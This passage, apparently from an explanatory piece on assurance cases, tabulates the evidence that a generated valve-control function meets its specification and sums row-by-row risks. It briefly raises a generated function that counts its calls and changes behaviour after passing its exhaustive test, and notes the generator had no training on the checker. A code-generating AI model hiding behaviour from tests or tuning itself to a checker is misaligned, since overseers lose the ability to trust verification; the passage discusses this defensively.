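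| Requirement | At most 5 points of movement per second | **Missing:** at 50 cycles a second, the specification permits 250 |
| Checker, version 1.2 | A 30-line program that tries all 10,201 input pairs | Two reviews; it rejects the faulty 8-bit variant on exactly 35 pairs |
| Trusted base | The checker's compiler, the test processor and the hash program | Same results with a second compiler and a second processor |
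| Input assumptions | `prev` is the valve's true position, and both inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 100 | Sensor tests; a range check before each call |
| Unproved: hidden state | The function depends only on its two inputs | Inspection of the machine code finds no stored data and no access to a clock |
| Unproved: running time | The function finishes within its 20-millisecond cycle | Measurements on the controller |
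| Attempts | Three candidates; the generator had no training on this checker | Submission log |

Testing the compiled function itself removes its compiler from the trusted base. The row on hidden state is necessary because a function could count its calls and change its behaviour after the 10,201st.

The table supports the claim that this binary meets version 2 of the specification, provided the listed assumptions hold. It doesn't support releasing the function, because the requirement row has no evidence. Under the repaired specification, the output also depends on the valve's recent movements. That creates far too many cases to try, so the checker row has to change from an exhaustive test to a proof.

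After the repair, the team could estimate the probability that each row is wrong, for instance 1% for the requirement, 0.5% for the input assumptions, 0.1% for the checker and trusted base together, and 0.1% for the unproved parts. The probability that at least one row is wrong is at most the sum, 1.7%, even if the errors are related. The requirement is the largest risk in this example, so the team should spend its next week with the engineers who look after the pipe. It should also reopen the claim whenever an entry changes. For example, a new processor with a shorter cycle would invalidate the requirement row.
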